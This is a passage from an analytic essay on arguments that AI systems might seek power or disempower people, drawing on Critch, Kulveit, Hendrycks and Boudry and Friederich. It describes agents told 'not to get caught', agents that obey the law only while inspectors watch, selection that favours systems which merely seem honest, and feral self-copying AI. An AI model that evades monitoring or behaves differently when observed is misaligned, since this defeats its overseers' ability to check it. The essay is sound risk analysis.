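Thorstad concludes that the leading defences don't establish that a wide range of intelligent agents would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The objections to the theorem are convincing, but they don't show what training will produce. The theorem depends much more on a coherent goal than Jenner and Treutlein's argument does, because the theorem concerns agents that choose optimally according to a reward function. Evidence that real systems are inconsistent is therefore another reason not to apply the theorem to them directly.

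### Would the argument also apply to corporations?

Grace tests the whole argument by replacing "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations can do things no individual can, their goals differ from most people's, and power helps them achieve those goals. By the same reasoning, they should be on course to take control of the future. They cause serious problems, but people don't generally regard them as a threat to human survival.

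Grace accepts that corporations may be safe because they consist of people, or because they aren't intelligent or coherent enough. But the original argument doesn't include these conditions, so anyone who relies on them has to add them and then show that AI systems would be different.

Yudkowsky replies in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* that the two differ in several ways. A corporation surpasses individuals mainly at work that many people can do in parallel. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any one of its engineers could, but a company the size of Microsoft playing Go in 2010 probably wouldn't have played much better than its strongest player. Adding staff also doesn't make anyone think faster. According to *Are corporations superintelligent?*, no number of people could program an operating system in one minute.

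A corporation also can't redesign its employees' brains, whereas an AI system might improve the algorithms it runs on. The AI could run copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, while a growing company has to hire people who have their own interests. An executive may turn down a profitable crime because they would go to prison and the company would keep most of the money. Arbital adds that neither corporations nor the people in them meet the conditions of the coherence theorems.

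Jenner and Treutlein argue that a corporation has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else, because it includes only a small part of humanity and coordinates even that part imperfectly. They argue that AI systems will keep getting more capable until they could become more powerful than everyone else. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* questions Grace's choice of corporations as the comparison, since the governments of the United States and China are far more powerful than any company. Comparing AI systems to governments is less reassuring, because governments have started world wars and built nuclear arsenals.

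Most of these replies concern speed, copying and dependence on people, and would hold even if an AI system had no coherent goal. An AI company that replaced its staff with copies of a model could work faster and expand more easily, and would no longer need employees who might refuse an order. It could lose most of the limits that make corporations manageable, even if its aims stayed as muddled as before. Grace's comparison is a good reason to doubt that goal-directedness and power-seeking are enough to cause disaster, but it is much weaker evidence about organizations that no longer depend on people.

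### Nobody to bargain with

The lack of a coherent goal could make a loop harder to control. People can offer an agent something it wants, threaten something it values, or switch it off. Gans's paperclip maker restrained itself because a power-seeking successor would have endangered its paperclips. A market has no preference that anyone could appeal to, and when one company leaves, others can take its customers.

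Some loops without a goal are easy to stop. Lenski's bacteria would stop evolving if nobody moved them to fresh flasks, and anyone with access to the computer can end a coding experiment. In both cases, one group controls something that every variant needs. The danger is greater when many people supply the resources and none of them can stop the others from doing so.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that tend to continue no matter who carries out each step. One example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times. It can be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one person to leave the group.

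In Critch's main story, companies adopt software that manages their staff, and those that don't fall behind. Automated companies start trading mostly with one another, and one of them automates the engineering of the software. The automated companies flood the market with cheap goods, so regulators struggle to show that anyone is being harmed. Eventually the companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate and governments demand better reports, but countries with looser rules attract more companies, and stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance. All three versions end the same way because they share the same competitive pressure to produce.

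How quickly automated firms displace others depends on how large an advantage automation gives them. Suppose half of an industry consists of automated firms that grow by 10% a year, and the other half keeps people in charge and grows by 5%. After 20 years, the firms with people in charge still have 28% of the industry. If the automated firms grow by 50% a year instead, the others have less than 3% after ten years. In the first case, governments would have decades to respond.

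An automated firm could trade as fast as any rival and still spend its profits on whatever its owners wanted, including clean water. For Critch's story to end in disaster, the owners must lose real control of their firms, or firms that protect human interests must grow more slowly than those that don't. Both are plausible, but Critch assumes them in the story without showing that they are likely.

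In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to expect a loss of control. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because these systems depend on people. A state needs workers to tax and soldiers to obey it. If it raises 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike would cost it more than half its income. If automation reduced that share to 5%, the state could ignore the strike. Losses of influence could also reinforce one another, since a state that relies on taxes from automated firms has a reason to favour those firms over its voters.

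This account doesn't require any AI system to plan a takeover or even want power. It assumes only that institutions find AI cheaper or more effective than people, and that legal rights lose their force once people have less to withhold. The second assumption is more doubtful. Pensioners keep their votes and property even though most no longer work. But other people in their societies still do, so pensioners are an imperfect guide to a society where hardly anyone works.

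### Selection among AI systems

Competition may also change the AI systems themselves. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. In his scenario, most companies tell their agents not to break the law, but less responsible ones tell them not to get caught. Agents told not to get caught have more options and generally do better. As months pass without a visible mistake, companies stop checking their agents' work. The designs that spread fastest then shape the next generation, and many generations could pass in a few minutes.

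Whether the less scrupulous agent does better depends on the penalties. Suppose an agent that obeys the law earns $100 a day, while one that breaks the law earns $110 but pays a $2,000 fine whenever the authorities catch it. If they catch it on 1% of days, fines average $20 a day, so it nets $90 and law-abiding agents spread. If they catch it on 0.2% of days, fines average $4 a day, so it nets $106 and lawbreaking agents spread.

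Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that selection tends to favour selfishness when it is blind, meaning that no intelligent agent chooses which variants reproduce. Their main objection is that the selection of AI systems has not been blind so far, because people have decided which ones to develop and release. They agree that AI systems could meet the minimal definition of natural selection, which requires only variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction. But dog breeding meets it too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders have stopped aggressive dogs from reproducing.

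Market competition doesn't necessarily take that choice away. Airlines have competed fiercely while flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Pan Am's security failures before the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has far more uses and its makers understand it less well. They also warn that "domesticated" AI can still be dangerous, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

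Boudry and Friederich are less convincing about deception. They argue that an AI system that hides its selfishness from its breeders must already be selfish, so selection among such systems can't explain where the selfishness came from. But in Harris's model, deception spreads without any program intending it. Similarly, cocker spaniels became appealing without intending to, because breeders kept the appealing ones. Breeders who can judge only how honest an AI system seems may select for seeming honest.

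Drexler made the related concession that power-seeking can emerge as an evolutionary tendency of a whole system of AI services, even if each service has a limited task and no wish for power. For example, suppose two services give equally good advice on running a data centre, but one more often recommends buying extra computers. If both run on the computers of the firms they advise, that service will come to have more copies, though neither service has any use for extra copies of itself.

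Both sides agree that the danger would be much greater if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestic animals going feral. *Evolvable AI*, by the biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Müller warns in a statement from the Hungarian research network HUN-REN that evolving AI systems "will be particularly hard to control". Boudry replies in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that such a scenario is further off than Müller and his coauthors suggest.

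The boundary between the two scenarios isn't sharp. Staff at AI companies still decide which models to train, but Anthropic's engineers already can't read code as fast as Claude writes it. If people approve changes they can't properly judge, they control reproduction only nominally, and something other than their judgment increasingly determines what spreads.

Feral AI systems might not remain under blind selection for long. Boudry and Friederich think that highly intelligent systems would plan their own evolution by explicit criteria, which they give as a reason to expect natural selection to matter less. This is not entirely reassuring, because a system that designs its successors by its own standards is close to Omohundro's self-improver. The argument from coherent goals could therefore become relevant again after selection had shaped the earlier systems.

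### Changing the aims or changing the test

The arguments call for different safeguards, depending on how far they rely on a coherent goal.

| Argument | What needs a coherent goal | What selection alone could supply | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal agents seek power (Turner and colleagues) | The premise that the agent maximizes a reward function | Nothing in the theorem itself | The agent's aims |
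| Hard objectives lead to power-seeking (Jenner and Treutlein) | Nothing, but the system must reliably achieve an objective | Systems that achieve hard objectives | The agent's aims, and limits on the methods it may use |
| Competition produces selfish AI (Hendrycks) | Nothing | The spread of selfish behaviour | The criterion, and who controls copying |
| Competition pushes people out (Critch) | Nothing | The spread of automated firms | The rules of competition |
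| Institutions stop needing people (Kulveit and colleagues) | Nothing | The spread of institutions that rely on AI | People's power over institutions |

Using only one kind of safeguard can fail. A developer might build an agent that never breaks the law. But if the authorities catch offenders on only 0.2% of days, customers who care only about earnings will prefer its dishonest rival, and the careful developer's work will affect a shrinking share of the market. Hendrycks makes this point about altruistic AI systems in general, and therefore recommends combining better motives and constraints for individual agents with institutions that encourage cooperation.

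A better criterion can also fail if the agents have bad aims. An agent that understands how inspectors work could obey the law only when they are watching. Raising the detection rate would then remove careless offenders and leave the ones best at recognizing an inspection. Critch regards work on agents' preferences and work on competitive pressure as complementary and arguably both necessary.

The people who can make these changes are often different. A developer can try to change its own model's aims without anyone else's agreement, but it has little power over what the rest of the industry rewards. If it alone refuses to sell agents that cut corners, customers can buy them from another company. A regulator that raises the detection rate from 0.2% to 1% makes cutting corners unprofitable for every firm in its jurisdiction, though firms may then move to a country that hasn't done the same.
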